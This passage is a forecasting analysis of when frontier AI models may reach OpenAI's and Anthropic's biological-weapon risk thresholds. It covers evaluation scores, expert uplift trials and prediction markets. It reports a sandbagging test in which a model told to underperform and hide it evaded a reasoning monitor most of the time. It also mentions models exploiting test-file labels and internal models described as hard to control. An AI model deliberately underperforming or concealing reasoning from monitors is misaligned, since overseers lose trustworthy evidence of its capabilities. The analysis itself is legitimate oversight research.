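| Experts, new weapons | Late 2026 | Critical and CBRN-4 |
| Novices, new weapons | Early 2028 | None |

Ånestrand had little direct evidence for the late 2026 date, because most published tests measured help for novices, so he used METR's time horizons for software instead. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024. At that rate, the 50% horizon would reach eight hours after roughly two doublings, in April 2026. The 80% horizon had usually been about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so he allowed another two doublings, until December 2026, for models to become reliable at eight-hour tasks. He thought a model that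 could do a day's expert work reliably, and much faster and more cheaply than a person, could probably give experts serious help with new weapons.

The arithmetic is sound. Without rounding, the wait is 3.8 doublings, or about 15 months, which ends in mid-November 2026. But the date depends heavily on the assumed doubling rate and the length of task a model must handle. At METR's longer-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the date moves to about the end of October 2027. At the faster rate, requiring a model to handle a 40-hour week instead of an eight-hour day moves it to late August 2027. Neither alternative is obviously worse than Ånestrand's choice, and he admitted that "significant support" was hard to define.

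The larger problem is the step from software ability to biology, and Astra is a direct test of it. Its attack on the browser took 41 hours of machine time without expert guidance, and a skilled person would probably have needed far longer than a working day. One success does not establish 80% reliability, but Astra very likely had the software ability Ånestrand had in mind. Yet it scored below the mark OpenAI set on all four of the company's tests for Critical biology.

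A likely explanation is that feedback comes faster in software than in biology. A model can run an exploit, get the result immediately, and try again thousands of times. Someone usually has to make a redesigned protein and test it in a laboratory to learn whether it works. Ånestrand acknowledged that measures from other fields are "at best very weak proxies" for biological risk. His date may still prove close, but the software trend gives little reason to expect it.

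The early 2028 date depends on an even broader assumption. Ånestrand imagined an expert virologist guiding people with undergraduate biology degrees through original research by phone and email. He thought a model that could do this would be close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. His median forecast for AGI was 2028, so he put this threshold shortly before it. But Axios reported that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, believed the company had reached AGI when it released Astra. If Brockman is right, AGI arrived before a model could meet even the expert threshold. More probably, people use the term too loosely for it to help predict when a model will gain a specific ability in biology.

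### How far OpenAI's models are from Critical biology

OpenAI replaced most of its tests for Critical biology while it was assessing Astra. The four current tests ask a model to predict the results of real experiments, and three of them use unpublished data. OpenAI treats the ability to predict these results as a rough proxy for the ability to design something new. It also tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse. Where both versions have a score, the table gives the better one.

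| What the model predicts | Astra | OpenAI's provisional mark |
|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells, of a kind used to deliver genes, assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which of several bat coronaviruses can enter cells with receptors from different mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

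These results give no usable trend. On the human protein, Astra improved on Sol by 0.10. Two more gains of that size would reach the mark, which extrapolation would put in 2027. On the virus shells, the two models were practically equal, so extrapolation would give no date. On the coronaviruses, Astra improved on Sol by only 0.02. The marks are also uncertain. OpenAI set them after internal discussion and advice from outside experts, including a survey of 14 of them for the three newest tests, and expects to change them.

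The tests can also fail in odd ways. OpenAI has retired one in which a model had to pick the proteins that bind to a target from groups of five. Nobody told the model that each group had exactly one right answer, but some versions inferred this from a label in the test's files. Sol had scored 7.6% on this test and Astra scored zero, a drop that is hard to explain as a real loss of ability.

A model could also deliberately score below its ability, which is more worrying. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and conceal this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such behaviour. There is no sign that Astra deliberately underperformed on the biology tests, but a low score is now weaker evidence that a model is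 below the threshold.

SecureBio's results were less reassuring than those from OpenAI's four tests. Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a new record, and was among the first models SecureBio had tested that could design plausible proteins within a set limit of time and computing power. When asked to rebuild biological AI tools from published papers, it produced versions that reached 83% of the originals' performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Ånestrand's comparison fits better here, in the kind of biology that most resembles software.

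### Anthropic's narrowing margin

Anthropic's system cards now call its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2, with CB-2 succeeding CBRN-4. Anthropic has so far judged every model to be below CB-2, but with less confidence than before. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", because the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon.

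The assessment relies mostly on studies with people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, notes that Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for this threshold since May 2026. Studies with experts are more realistic than automated tests, but they are slow, small and hard for outsiders to repeat.

In a November trial of Mythos 5.2, experts used the model on one task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 to reproduce work done with Opus 5.5. If 16 hours is two working days, Mythos 5.2 made the experts roughly seven times as fast, by the graders' estimate.

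However, no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and analysing data, but it cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated small variations on old work as new ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it. He also doubted this method would catch the decisive model in advance.

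His question matters for forecasting as well as safety. The time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, and a forecaster could extrapolate that trend if Anthropic had said how much time saved would count as crossing the threshold. Because it hasn't, the forecaster has to guess when Anthropic's staff will decide that a model has crossed it. The feasibility scores suggest that this won't happen soon, but the models' judgment could improve suddenly, which would make the time they save far more dangerous.

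Anthropic's releases follow the same pattern as Astra's. Anthropic kept the split between a public Fable and a restricted Mythos in its 2026 release (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for access to Mythos. A future model above CB-2 could be released in the same restricted form.

### Whether the 2027 forecasts can still resolve

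Three small forecasts put the top biology threshold in 2027 or at its end:

| Forecast | Date or probability | Forecasters | Copy of the page from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, OpenAI reports Critical in biology | 16 August 2027 | 1 | 16 November 2025 |
| Metaculus, Anthropic reports CBRN-4 | 16 October 2027 | 3 | 16 November 2025 |
| Manifold, Anthropic reaches ASL-4 | 12% by mid-2026, 20% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 | Apparently 5 | 18 December 2025 |

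The OpenAI date comes from a Metaculus question that can resolve normally as long as the framework keeps its Critical level, which OpenAI has promised to revise. Few people were involved, so the two-month gap between the first two dates should not be read as a view about which company is ahead.

The Manifold market *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* is about the safety level above the one that Anthropic activated in 2025. Traders gave a 50% chance by the end of 2027 but 48% by the middle of 2028, which is inconsistent because the later deadline includes the earlier one. A model's ability to automate AI research could also trigger ASL-4, so the market is only partly about biology. On biology alone, no model crossed the threshold by the mid-2026 deadline, so the 12% forecast scores 0.01.

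Anthropic's changes of wording are a bigger obstacle. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) asks about "CBRN risk level 4", a name the company no longer uses. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. The policy adopted in February also puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview assessment. Anthropic could in principle stop stating clearly whether a model has reached a threshold, but it has given a clear answer for each new Mythos model.

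The new wording may also be harder to meet. The 2025 wording, about help to a state's weapons programme, gave "substantially accelerating existing processes" as an example. A model that does 15 days of expert work in two days arguably fits that example, and Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers comes close to the old definition. Neither resolves the question, which requires Anthropic to report that a model reached the threshold. But a forecaster using the 2025 definition could reasonably say that models met it in 2026, more than a year before the median date, even though no model has crossed Anthropic's current threshold.

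The fairest solution is to treat CB-2 as the successor to CBRN-4 and resolve the question when Anthropic announces that a model has crossed it, while recording that the definition changed. AI Digest did something similar in its survey when OpenAI renamed its categories. The question would then measure how well people predicted Anthropic's decision. Ånestrand forecast the ability itself, so comparisons with his date would need care. By his standard, late 2026 looks roughly right if faster work counts as serious help, but too early if the help must include sound new ideas.

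### Models that stay inside the company

All these forecasts depend on what companies disclose, and most of the evidence comes when they release a model. Releases may be becoming a less reliable guide to what companies have built. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might delay or withhold models, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

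These are the views of employees. Neither company had announced that it would stop releasing its best models, and both had released new ones earlier that month. Even so, a forecaster can no longer assume that a model that crosses a threshold will be generally released within weeks, as Astra was. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a company's model crosses a threshold by some deadline. If the company always releases such models promptly, the chance of a general release by then is also close to 70%. If there is a 40% chance that it keeps the model to itself, the chance of a general release drops to 42%.

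Trend lines have a related problem, because forecasters usually plot a model's ability against its release date. If companies hold models back for six months and the time horizon for hacking doubles every 4.7 months, the best internal model has a horizon about 2.4 times as long as the best public one. A constant delay would shift the whole line without changing its slope. But if companies hold back only their most dangerous models, or hold them for longer each time, public releases will make progress look slower than it is, and the trend could appear to flatten when companies are most worried about their models.

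Companies may still announce that a model has crossed a threshold even if they don't release it. Four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed that the model might be Critical, and its rules require safeguards for a Critical model during development. Anthropic's August risk report includes notes on unreleased models, one of them identified only as "Model 2". A High model is easier to miss, because OpenAI's rules require safeguards at that level only before deployment, and a company that never deployed the model might have no reason to announce it. For the top thresholds, the company's statement is therefore a better event to forecast than the release, provided that the question's writers specify from the start whether a model that is never released to the public counts.
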